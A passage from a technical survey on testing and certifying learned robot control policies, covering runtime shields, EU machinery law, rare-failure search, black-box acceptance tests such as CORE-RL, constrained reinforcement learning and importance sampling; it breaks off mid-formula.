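Suppose a learned policy controls a parcel-sorting robot arm and swings it towards a worker once an hour. A scanner detects the worker and triggers a protective stop. If the stop fails once in a million hours and otherwise always halts the arm in time, the arm hits someone about once in a million hours. A policy that did this ten times as often would barely change that rate. The safety engineer therefore doesn't need to estimate the policy's failure probability, so a factory can use a policy that nobody can certify.

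This is a runtime shield whose own failure rate engineers can calculate. But it protects people only if the scanner detects them, the arm can stop within the available distance, and a stationary arm is safe. Stopping the arm won't stop a bottle it has already thrown. Where people work beside a robot without a fence, the 2025 standard also limits the force and pressure of any contact, and it treats clamping a person's hand separately from pushing their arm.

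European law similarly distinguishes protective functions from everything else a machine does. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Under the regulation, a safety component may be software. A policy that only picks up parcels would normally fall outside these definitions, while a network that detects people and triggers the stop would perform a safety function.

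The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. A European Parliament summary lists six product categories that need third-party assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether a network counts as self-evolving if its developers freeze the weights before sale.

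The EU published a law amending its AI Act on 24 July 2026. Requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now be solely in the Machinery Regulation, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards. Manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes. The European Commission still has to write the more detailed AI requirements, and *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives 2 August 2028 as the expected date. That could leave a gap of about a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation takes effect.

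### A robot that falls when it stops

ISO 10218 is written for workplaces that exclude the public. It does not cover medical robots, consumer products or service robots in places open to the public, so a robot dog in a shopping centre is outside the standard regardless of how its policy was produced.

Legged robots are harder to make safe, even in a factory. An arm bolted to the floor is usually safest when it stops, but a humanoid that loses power while carrying a box can fall on someone nearby. Keeping its balance protects people, so if a learned policy does the balancing, engineers can no longer treat that policy as irrelevant to safety. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Without an agreed definition of a safe stop for these robots, each manufacturer has to make its own safety case,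 which would include an estimate of how often the policy lets the robot fall.

### Testing where earlier versions failed

A good walking policy rarely falls, so random testing is a slow way to find its failures. Training also produces many worse policies that fall often, and in 2018 Uesato and colleagues used those early failures to choose tests for the finished policy.

During training, the program records the starting conditions of each episode, how far training has progressed, and whether the episode ended in failure. A second network learns from these records to predict the chance of failure. The tester then draws a large batch of starting conditions at random, which takes almost no compute, and runs the simulator only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. If the policy succeeds, the tester draws another batch.

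Uesato and colleagues tried this on a simulated driver and a simulated humanoid, both trained by reinforcement learning. The method found failures in 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for the driver and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. For a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes, this means finding a fall after about 35. Estimating the failure probability, with a correction for the deliberate choice of hard cases, took 14 times fewer episodes for the driver and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. These reductions are smaller because one good guess is enough to find a failure, whereas an estimate must also account for failures where the predicted risk is low.

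The method assumes that the final policy fails in roughly the same situations as earlier versions did. Suppose early versions of a walking robot trip over high bumps, so the predictor learns to pick high bumps. If the final version walks with a long stride and fails only in shallow dips, the search will keep testing it on bumps it now handles well, and finding no failures will be weak evidence that the robot is safe.

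*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) independently checked the method on a car trained by reinforcement learning to brake before an obstacle. A harder version of the task added a patch of road with varying friction. Random testing needed 22,252 episodes on average to find each failure, and the predictor needed 36. Training had taken 15,000 episodes, and the same number of random tests would have had about an even chance of finding no failures.

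The predictor's quality also varied widely, depending on how training had gone. During reinforcement learning, a policy can get worse before it gets better, and its old failures may then be a poor guide to its new ones. Limiting the size of each training update helped only a little. Fitting a probability distribution to the known failures and drawing new tests from it helped more. Over ten failures, this method took 6 episodes per failure, compared with 24 for the predictor, and it could also incorporate each new failure during the search.

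### A robot dog on bumpy ground

More recent work uses failure prediction to improve a policy as well as test it. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (July 2026), He, Tian and colleagues applied this approach to the Go2, a four-legged robot that they trained and tested in the MuJoCo simulator. The original policy, trained with PPO, failed in 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ of its runs, or about one in 2,800, so ordinary training would rarely include the situations where the policy most needed to improve.

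In the simulation, the robot walks over round bumps and dips. Each is defined by its distance ahead, sideways offset, radius and height, which ranges from −10 to +10 centimetres. Each of these four parameters has ten possible values, giving 10,000 combinations. A run counts as a failure if the robot tips over, hits the ground hard with its body or thigh, gets stuck, or doesn't reach the end in time, even if it was only slow.

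The *criticality world model* is a small network that takes in the robot's state, the shape of the nearby ground and a candidate bump, and returns a risk score. World models usually predict what will happen next, but this one predicts only risk. He and colleagues train it on runs of the current policy. They label the last four time steps before a failure as dangerous and the other steps as safe, and keep only one safe step in a hundred so that the rare dangerous steps make up a larger share of the training data. The output ranks situations by risk but is not a calibrated probability, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of falling.

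While collecting new training data, the program scores all 10,000 bumps at each step. If the highest score is above 0.3, it picks a bump with probability proportional to its score, except for 1% of picks, which are uniformly random. If no score is above 0.3, it picks at random. It then reweights the collected runs to bring the mix of ground closer to the original one, and trains a copy of the policy, the *specialist*, on them. During a walk, a gate switches control from the original policy to the specialist when the highest risk score is above a threshold.

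He and colleagues repeated the cycle six times. With the threshold at 0.8, the failure rate fell from 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.43 × 10⁻⁴, mostly in the first three rounds. Lowering the threshold to 0.5, so that the specialist was used more often, reduced the rate to 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ with no further training. This change accounted for nearly half of the total reduction. A comparison policy that trained on randomly chosen ground hardly improved, but its training settings were also different, so we can't tell from the Go2 results how much the choice of bumps contributed.

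The final estimate comes from 120,000 simulated runs that oversampled difficult ground and were weighted to correct for this. In matched runs, the new system succeeded in 681 cases where the original policy had failed and failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. It is clearly better overall, but it introduced about one new failure for every two it fixed. A test set containing only the original policy's failures would have missed all 335 new failures.

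The same network's scores also determine where the specialist trains, when the gate switches to it and which cases are tested. If a dangerous dip gets a low score, the specialist gets little practice there, the gate may leave the original policy in control, and the test may sample the dip only a hundredth as often as random testing would. The weights correct for this undersampling on average over many tests, but any single test could miss the dip and underestimate the failure rate.

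These figures aren't per hour, so they don't convert directly into a performance level. If a run lasted ten seconds, the improved Go2 would fail about once in 19 hours of walking, while even level a allows at most one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours. Most of the Go2's failures would hurt nobody, and few warehouse floors are this bumpy, but the gap is large enough to matter if balance counts as a safety function.

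### From the simulator to a real arm

He and colleagues' hardware result comes from a Piper robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. They did not test the Go2 on hardware. The arm's policy was trained by *imitation*, meaning that the network learned to copy recorded expert demonstrations, without rewards or trial and error. Some of their five experiments use imitation and others use reinforcement learning.

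| Task | How the policy learned | Where they tested it | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go2 walking | Reinforcement learning | Simulator | 0.036% | 0.015% |
| Arm stacking cubes and inserting pegs (ManiSkill) | Reinforcement learning | Simulator | 5.84% | 2.08% |
| Arm tasks from LIBERO | Imitation | Simulator | 1.87% | 1.40% |
| Two-armed tasks from RoboTwin | Imitation | Simulator | 14.40% | 13.30% |
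| Piper arm and banana | Imitation | Real robot | 11.15% | 3.72% |

The ManiSkill result is the best evidence that practising on risky cases helps. After 12 rounds, the failure rate was 2.34% with guided practice and 3.36% with random practice. Both versions used the same optimizer settings, and the specialist stayed in control throughout, so the gate did not affect the difference.

On RoboTwin, the specialist alone failed 16.3% of the time, more often than the policy it came from, because training on hard cases had weakened its ordinary behaviour. It improved results only when combined with the original policy. The gates for RoboTwin and LIBERO use object states taken directly from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras.

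The real arm's improvement looks large but is based on 50 trials, which were weighted unequally and so gave roughly as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. The 95% interval is 6.2% to 16.7% for the original policy and 1.3% to 6.6% for the improved one. This is reasonable evidence of an improvement on this task, but it doesn't show whether a Go2 would fall less often on real ground.

### One policy, two simulators

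A policy's results can change completely from one simulator to another. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a study from the company AgentAI, tested GR00T N1.6, an NVIDIA robot model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Kim trained the model further, again by imitation, on LIBERO demonstrations. It then succeeded in 97.65% of LIBERO's test runs, which use the MuJoCo simulator. With the same weights, it failed all 68 pick-and-place scenarios in another simulator, Isaac Sim. In every one, the gripper closed without touching the object.

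Sixty-eight failures in a row put a 95% upper confidence limit of about 4.3% on the success rate in Isaac Sim, so bad luck can't explain the difference. But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the simulator. Kim writes at one point that the environment, camera and starting conditions stayed fixed, but elsewhere lists different objects, table layouts, lighting and cameras. Kim also cites earlier work in which models' scores on LIBERO fell from above 90% to almost zero after object positions or wording changed within the same simulator.

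A fault in the test setup is also possible. Kim rules this out because a scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios. But a scripted controller normally calculates its movements from known object positions, so it wouldn't reveal a problem with the camera images or with the conversion of the network's outputs into arm movements. Six other model entries, including GR00T before the extra training, also scored zero, even in the easiest scenes. They may all transfer badly, or the same fault may have affected them all.

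Scripted controllers' results varied greatly with the test conditions. The scripted controller never failed on the 68 scenarios, but when Kim ran a scripted controller on the same model of arm under 10,000 combinations of friction, weight, object size and other conditions, it succeeded in 33.3% of them. Both figures come from Isaac Sim, and neither reflects the distribution of operating conditions in a particular factory.

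Kim then concentrated another 10,000 runs on conditions with success rates between 30% and 70%, to map where the controller starts to fail. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but one of the resulting recommendations is unsafe. Kim suggests operating the arm only where the friction coefficient is above 0.49, but near that limit the controller would fail about half its picks, and Kim's own test for deployment requires at least 92% success.

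### What a simulated failure rate leaves out

As with the drone, a tight bound from one simulator applies only to that simulator and may be of little use for predicting failure rates in other settings. Ten thousand runs on LIBERO would put GR00T's failure rate at 2.35%, give or take 0.3 percentage points, but its failure rate in Isaac Sim was 100%.

Simulated failures can still help train alarms for real robots if the final alarm thresholds are set on real runs. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) studies alarms that use the internal activity of an imitation-trained policy to warn when a run is likely to fail. The alarms become unreliable when clutter, lighting or instructions differ from those in the runs used to set the threshold. Adding deliberately altered runs helped, and alarms trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs did better than those trained on real runs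 alone.

The improved alarms were still weak. On one real robot policy, their average F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but an alarm that went off on every run would have scored 0.73 because failures were common. A runtime shield that depended on such an alarm would need testing where the robot will work.

Running a policy in a second simulator is an easy way to expose a large disagreement between the two. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both simulators can leave out the same hazard, such as a wet floor. For a robot like the Go2, testing on real ground may be more practical than it sounds. Supporting an upper limit of 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure probability per walk, at 95% confidence, would take about 20,400 walks without a failure. At one minute per walk, including the reset, ten robots could finish in about a day and a half, although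 the ground would have to vary enough for the walks to count as independent.

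## An acceptance test for a policy supplied without its code

The tests so far assume that the tester has the policy, and sometimes its training records too. A company that buys a controller may have neither. GS and colleagues, at IIT Madras and Ericsson Research, give the example of a phone network that buys antenna control from several vendors. To protect trade secrets, a vendor may supply only a sealed program or a remote service, so the buyer can send an observation and receive an action but can't inspect the policy.

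CORE-RL is a procedure for deciding whether to accept a policy supplied without its code. The buyer runs the policy in their own simulator for thousands of episodes and counts failures by their own definition. This can reveal that the vendor trained for a goal that leaves out something the buyer cares about, or that the policy works only with perfect sensors.

### Training with a limit on cost

A vendor who wants a safe policy may well use *constrained reinforcement learning*. At each step the simulator returns a cost as well as a reward, for instance 1 for every step spent in a hazardous zone. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form of the problem:

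maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit.

Ordinary training algorithms maximise a single number, so developers usually subtract λ times the cost from the reward at each step. The weight λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the training program keeps adjusting it:

λ ← λ + α(J_c(π) − d), with λ never below zero.

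Suppose the limit is 25, the current policy averages a cost of 45, and the step size α is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.2, and each unit of cost takes away 0.2 more reward. Once the average cost drops below 25, λ falls. Kushwaha and colleagues compare λ to a price. The developer doesn't have to guess how large a penalty will keep the drone away from the tree, because training finds the penalty that holds the average cost near the limit.

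### Why an average cost is a poor limit on failures

The limit applies to the average over many runs, and an average can hide bad runs, as with the wheeled vehicle's time in hazardous zones. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that such a constraint does not guarantee that every run stays within the limit.

A limit on the average cost does imply a weak limit on the failure probability. Suppose the average is at most 25 and a run counts as a failure when its cost exceeds 100. Costs cannot be negative, so if more than a quarter of runs had costs above 100, the average would be above 25. The failure probability is therefore at most 25%, which is too loose a limit to be much use for a vehicle.

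Policies with almost the same average cost can differ in how often they incur a very high cost. GS and colleagues trained policies for three simulated robots with a cost limit of 25. SafetyAnt is a four-legged robot that must run without breaking a speed limit, and SafetyCar and SafetyPointGoal must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. One algorithm's policies had average costs of 29.7, 28.9 and 29.3 respectively, all somewhat above the limit. But the ant's cost exceeded 100 in none of 10,000 runs, the car's in 3.0% and the point robot's in 2.1%.

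Developers can constrain the failure probability directly by setting the cost to 1 for a failure event and 0 otherwise, as long as they don't discount later costs. Policies are harder to train under this constraint. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) points out that a small error in the model can move runs across the failure threshold, so a policy that seems to meet the limit may actually exceed it.

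Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies under constraints that can include a maximum collision probability, and ran them on a real Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone. They also proved a limit on how far a policy can violate its constraint during training, but the theorem requires about 212,000 new episodes per update just to estimate the failure probability to within one percentage point at each of 500 updates, with 95% confidence overall, and more to estimate the direction of each update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their practical training does not meet all of the theorem's assumptions. A buyer therefore has good reason to test a policy even if the vendor trained it with a safety constraint.

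### Counting unfinished tasks as failures

In CORE-RL, an episode fails if the policy does not complete the task or if its total cost exceeds a budget, which GS and colleagues set at 100. They use both criteria because a policy can avoid all safety violations by ending every episode immediately.

Their results for SafetyAnt show that a safety score can be misleading on its own. One policy trained without a cost limit exceeded the budget in 99.8% of runs. With 5% sensor noise, it never exceeded the budget but failed the task in 93.6% of runs, presumably because the robot fell before it could exceed the speed limit.

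### Nine tests and one confidence level

The buyer repeats the test with noise added to the policy's observations and to its commands. In the main experiments, each kind of noise had a strength of 0, 0.05 or 0.10 as a fraction of the signal's full range, which gave nine settings. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes in each setting and computed the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure probability. They accepted a setting only if the bound was at most 5%, and the accepted settings make up the policy's operational design domain.

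At 90% confidence, each of the nine bounds has up to a 10% chance of falling below the true failure probability. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could reach 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error by the number of bounds. This gives 0.10 / 9, or about 0.011, so each bound has to hold with 98.9% confidence. The chance that any of the nine is wrong is then at most 10%, whether or not the errors are independent.

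With this many episodes, the correction raises the bound only slightly, from 0.94% to 1.04% for 81 failures in 10,000. But GS and colleagues apply it separately to each policy and each type of noise. A buyer who tests policies from several vendors and picks one that passes would need to divide the 10% further.

### Which policies passed

The table gives the results without noise for three of the four algorithms. TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), like PPO, limits how much each update can change the policy. "Lagrangian" marks the versions trained with a cost limit.

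| Robot | Algorithm | Task not done | Over budget | Either | Upper bound | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafetyAnt | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Reject |
| SafetyAnt | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | Reject |
| SafetyAnt | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.04% | Accept |
| SafetyCar | TRPO | 0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% | Reject |
| SafetyCar | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | Reject |
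| SafetyCar | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.10% | Reject |
| SafetyPointGoal | TRPO | 0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.1% | Reject |
| SafetyPointGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | Reject |
| SafetyPointGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.28% | Accept |

Training with a cost limit did not reliably produce a safe policy. On SafetyAnt, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian were both trained with a limit of 25, but PPO-Lagrangian exceeded a budget of 100 in 80% of runs.

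TRPO-Lagrangian narrowly missed passing on SafetyCar. It failed 460 times in 10,000, which is below 5%, and it would have passed without the Bonferroni correction, with a bound of 4.88% at 90% confidence. It did pass when random noise disturbed its commands, with 444 and 435 failures, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

In GS and colleagues' detailed results, the SafetyCar policy failed the test in all three settings with no command delay and passed in all six with a delay of two or five time steps. These results contradict their statement that the policy is unreliable when its commands arrive late. The delayed car also earned less reward, so it may simply have made slower progress and met fewer hazards.

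### Noise in the sensors

Sensor noise had a far larger effect than noise in the commands. For TRPO-Lagrangian on SafetyPointGoal, Gaussian noise (random errors with a bell-shaped distribution) gave these failure rates:

| Sensor noise | Command noise | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2.9% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 3.0% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 38.9% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 67.4% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 68.2% |

A buyer could conclude that this policy needs good sensors, but not how good they must be. The grid has no settings between perfect sensors, where the policy passes easily, and 5% noise, where it fails badly. Many real sensors would fall in that gap. The nine bounds apply only to the nine tested settings, and drawing a smooth boundary between them on a chart adds no evidence.

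The noise levels are also invented. For an obstacle sensor with a range of 30 metres, noise of 0.10 would mean typical errors of 3 metres, while a real sensor might be accurate to a few centimetres until rain covers the lens. For the result to describe real use, a buyer would have to replace the grid with measurements from the actual equipment.

Another set of tests used what GS and colleagues call adversarial noise, which should be the hardest kind because it aims to make the policy fail. With adversarial sensor noise of strength 0.06, the SafetyPointGoal policy failed in 2.9% of runs, the same as with no noise. Uniform random noise of strength 0.05 made it fail in 25%. Either the attack was very weak or the two strengths are on different scales. Either way, the adversarial results do not show that the policy can withstand a deliberate attack.

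### What a buyer could conclude

The failure bounds are sound for the exact policy, simulator and noise setting tested. Each algorithm was trained only once, from a single random seed. This is no problem for a buyer, who wants to know about one particular policy, but the results can't show that TRPO-Lagrangian is generally safer than PPO-Lagrangian, because another training run might reverse the order.

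The 5% threshold is very lenient for a physical machine. A delivery drone that made ten flights an hour and failed on 5% of them would fail once every two hours. The figure discussed earlier for a medium-risk drone operation was one loss of control in 1,000 hours. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because many CORE-RL failures are only unfinished tasks. But even 10,000 episodes without a failure would give a corrected bound of 0.045%, about one failure in 2,200 episodes, so the method would need far more episodes to support aviation's limits. GS and colleagues leave the threshold to the buyer, who can choose a stricter one.

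The cost budget matters just as much. When GS and colleagues lowered it from 100 to 25 for TRPO-Lagrangian on SafetyPointGoal, the average bound over the nine adversarial settings rose from 3.3% to 47.5%. The policy's training limit was also 25, but that limit applied to its average cost, and roughly half of its runs exceeded 25.

CORE-RL also computes a lower bound on average reward using Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only the range of possible rewards. For TRPO-Lagrangian on SafetyPointGoal, the average reward was 21.7 and the lower bound was −278. The gap of about 300 implies an assumed range of about 20,000. This bound is too loose to distinguish a good policy from one that barely moves. On SafetyAnt, where rewards average 2,863, the same gap matters much less.

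*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which is never looser than Hoeffding's. Using it can at best halve the width of the interval, so the buyer would still need a realistic range. With a range of 100, Hoeffding's gap would shrink to 1.5.

GS and colleagues also suggest saving effort by starting with a small test and adding runs only while acceptance still looks possible. At 90% confidence, a policy can meet the 5% threshold with no failures in 45 runs, one in 77, two in 105 or three in 132. Checking at each of these points and stopping at the first success weakens the test. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 10% chance of passing at 45 runs, but about a 20% chance of passing at one of the four checks.

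Budde and colleagues warn that this kind of repeated checking invalidates the stated confidence level, even with Clopper–Pearson bounds. Of ten tools that choose the number of runs automatically, they found that only two used a sound method for estimating probabilities by default. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of episodes in advance.

If the policy is a remote service, the vendor can also change it after the test. The buyer would need a contractual guarantee or technical proof that the tested version is still the one running.

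### Putting the test inside the training

CORE-RL can reject a policy but can't repair it. A developer who has the policy's weights can use the failures to improve it. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines training with *statistical model checking*, which simulates a system on random scenarios to estimate how often it breaks a requirement. The method trains a policy on a small set of scenarios and then tests it on new ones. It adds any scenarios the policy fails to the training set and trains again, until a fresh test finds no failures.

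Passing the test certifies, with confidence 1 − δ, that the policy fails in at most a fraction ε of scenarios. With δ and ε both set to 1%, the formula for clean runs gives 459 scenarios. This guarantee is useful but modest. It cannot establish, for example, the claim by Curcio, Mancini and Tronci that their simulated humanoid never falls, whatever its starting position. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell once in 110,000 episodes, so it would almost always pass a test of 459 scenarios.

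*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, August 2026) extends the method to find out how large a range of starting conditions a policy can handle. The extension, Curr-ES, trains the policy with an *evolution strategy*, which is related to reinforcement learning and also works by trial and error. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the network, runs each one through the scenarios, and moves the weights towards those of the copies that did better.

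Curr-ES starts from a conventional controller, designed from a simplified linear model of the machine. The same calculation gives an ellipsoid of starting states from which that controller is provably safe if the model is accurate. The program trains and verifies a neural network policy on this ellipsoid, then stretches the ellipsoid slightly along one axis and repeats both steps. If the new policy passes, the program keeps the larger region and moves to the next axis. If no policy passes, it returns to the last verified policy and stops stretching that axis. The process ends when no axis can be stretched further.

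The final region was 6.14 times as large as the original for a cartpole, a cart that balances a pole, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor drone. The cartpole's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has twelve, so if these figures refer to volume, each axis grew by about 57% on average in both cases.

Curr-ES policies had no failures in the final tests with ε and δ at 1%. Policies trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, did much worse, including when it had a Lagrangian cost limit:

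| Failure rate in the enlarged region | Cartpole | Quadrotor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curr-ES | 0% | 0% |
| Soft actor-critic | 20.2% | 18.7% |
| Soft actor-critic with cost limit | 7.1% | 54.1% |

Some of Curr-ES's advantage may come from extra computation. Training it for the quadrotor took 14 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, while training the reinforcement learning policies took about ten hours on one core.

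The guarantee is also weaker if the program tests many candidate policies before one passes, because a lucky pass becomes more likely. Curcio and colleagues describe no correction for this. The test also draws starting states uniformly from the ellipsoid. In twelve dimensions, 72% of such states lie in the outer tenth of the distance from the centre to the boundary, so most runs start from extreme states. This makes the test demanding, but the 1% isn't an estimate of how often the drone would fail in ordinary flight.

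### From the verified region to a real drone

Curcio and colleagues then tried the policies on a real cartpole and a real quadrotor, with and without a powerful fan blowing on them. The best policy had trained with noise in its observations and commands. On the cartpole, it settled in 58 to 86 time steps, or less than two seconds, while the conventional controller usually took more than 900 steps. The quadrotor flew between waypoints in an indoor cage while cameras tracked its position. Both Curr-ES policies completed the course in the wind, and the one trained with noise flew more smoothly. The conventional controller failed in the wind, despite its mathematical guarantee, because the real drone did not match the linear model well enough.

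The first policies to pass verification, at an earlier stage of training, had the same 1% certificate as the final ones, but for the original, smaller region. Of these, the cartpole policy trained without noise failed to stabilise the pole, and neither quadrotor policy completed the course in a second, more detailed simulator. A policy can therefore have a valid certificate from one simulator and still fail in another, as with the robot arm in the previous section.

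Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for moving to real hardware, and propose its size as a measure of readiness. This is plausible because a policy that can recover from more extreme states has more room for error when the simulator is wrong. But the final policies had also trained for longer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of region size from that of longer training. The hardware tests also left out the reinforcement learning policies, because they deployed only controllers that had passed verification or had a mathematical guarantee. Curcio and colleagues report no failure rate for the real machines, and a few successful flights in a cage would support only a very loose bound on it.

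## Estimating failures too rare to wait for

Ten thousand simulated episodes can show that a policy fails in fewer than 1% of runs. They are little help with a policy that fails once in 50,000 runs, because about 82% of tests that size would contain no failures. A test without failures still gives an upper bound on the failure probability, but developers often need the probability itself, for instance to tell which of two policies is safer or whether retraining helped.

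*Monte Carlo testing* means running the system on randomly drawn conditions and counting failures. Work on rare events usually writes μ for the failure probability and keeps p for the operating distribution. N independent runs produce Nμ failures on average, and the count typically varies by about √(Nμ), so the relative error of the estimate is about

√(Nμ) / (Nμ) = 1/√(Nμ).

A pendulum-balancing controller that fails with probability 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ will fail 0.98 times on average in 50,000 runs, so the estimated probability has a relative error of about 100%. In some 38% of such tests, there would be no failures and the estimate would be zero. Reducing the relative error to 10% requires 100 failures, which takes 5.1 million runs on average.

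### Importance sampling by hand

Suppose a drone meets a single gust whose strength X follows a standard normal distribution, and the drone hits a tree if X is above 4. The failure probability is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, so estimating it with a 10% relative error by plain random sampling would take about 3.2 million gusts.

*Importance sampling* draws the gusts from a different distribution, the *proposal* q, which makes strong gusts common. The correction for this rests on multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral that defines μ:

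μ = ∫ 1_fail(x) p(x) dx = ∫ 1_fail(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx,

where 1_fail(x) is 1 if gust x causes a crash and 0 otherwise. The last expression is an average over draws from q, so the tester can estimate it from N such draws:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) 1_fail(xᵢ), with weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The estimate is right on average for any proposal that can produce every failure that p can produce.

For the drone, let q be a normal distribution with the same spread but centred on 4. The weight is then

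w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x).

About half the draws now cause a crash. Six of them might look like this:

| Gust drawn | Crash? | Contribution to the sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.9 | No | 0 |
| 3.2 | No | 0 |
| 3.7 | No | 0 |
| 4.1 | Yes | 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4.6 | Yes | 3.04 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5.3 | Yes | 1.85 × 10⁻⁶ |

The sum divided by six is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is already the right order of magnitude. Over all possible draws, the squared contribution averages e¹⁶ × P(X > 8), or 5.51μ². Subtracting μ² leaves a variance of 4.51μ² per draw, so the relative error with N draws is √(4.51/N). It falls to 10% at about 450 draws, 7,000 times fewer than plain testing needs.

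### Finding a good proposal

The best possible proposal would draw only failures, each in proportion to its real probability. Every weight would then equal μ, so a single run would give μ exactly. But writing that distribution down requires already knowing μ, so practical methods try to approximate it.

The *cross-entropy method* does this in rounds. The tester picks a family of distributions, such as normals with an adjustable centre, and starts with the ordinary one. In the drone example, the strongest tenth of ordinary gusts lie above 1.28 and average 1.76, so the next proposal is centred on 1.76. The strongest tenth of gusts drawn from that proposal lie above 3.04, and their weighted average is 3.32, which becomes the next centre. In the third round, the strongest tenth lie above 4.60, which is past the crash threshold of 4, so the program uses 4 instead. The centre settles at 4.23, the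 average strength of a gust that causes a crash.

### The failure mode on the other side

Now suppose that a gust from the opposite side, with X below −4, also causes a crash. The true failure probability doubles to 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. But a proposal centred on 4 draws a value below −4 with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so 450 draws would still give an estimate near 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value. The apparent relative error would still be about 10%, and the test results would contain no sign that the estimate was too low.

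In theory the estimator is still unbiased, and its variance is finite. Any draw below −4 would have a weight of at least e²⁴, or 26 billion, so over enough repetitions these rare draws would make up for the shortfall in the other estimates. But reaching a 10% relative error would take around 10¹⁷ draws. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, design proposals that guarantee finite variance, but warn that finite variance alone does not make an estimate stable with a fixed number of draws.

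The missed mode can also be the more likely one. If crashes on the left begin at −3, the true probability is 1.38 × 10⁻³, 44 times the estimate. Five thousand plain runs would expose this error, since about seven of them would crash. They probably wouldn't expose it if the missed mode were as rare as the one already found.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this example and show that the same problem occurs in practice. They applied the cross-entropy method to a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions. With a single normal distribution as the proposal, the method found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, while its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. A mixture of two normals worked well, but choosing two required knowing something about the answer in advance.

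### Disturbances that build up over time

A real controller faces a new disturbance at every time step, so the weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step. If the proposal shifts a normal disturbance by half a standard deviation at every step, the average squared weight grows by 28% per step. It reaches about 150 after 20 steps and about 5 × 10²¹ after 200. A few runs with enormous weights would then determine the estimate.

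One remedy is to disturb the system only when a disturbance could change the outcome. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses this idea in a method called SPAIS. SPAIS draws each disturbance x from a proposal distribution, q(x | s), that depends on the system's current state s. The proposal is a normal distribution, and a small neural network computes its mean and spread from the state.

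If d(x | s) is the ordinary distribution of disturbances, the weight of a run with T steps is

w = ∏ d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ), multiplying over t from 1 to T.

The physics and the controller's choices have the same probabilities under both distributions, so those probabilities cancel. The tester has to know how likely each disturbance is, but doesn't need a formula for the controller.

The network starts out imitating the ordinary disturbances and then learns to cause failures. At first nearly every run is safe, and a score of 0 for safe and 1 for failed would give the program nothing to learn from. SPAIS therefore uses a smoothed score while it trains:

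score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f − γ)/β)),

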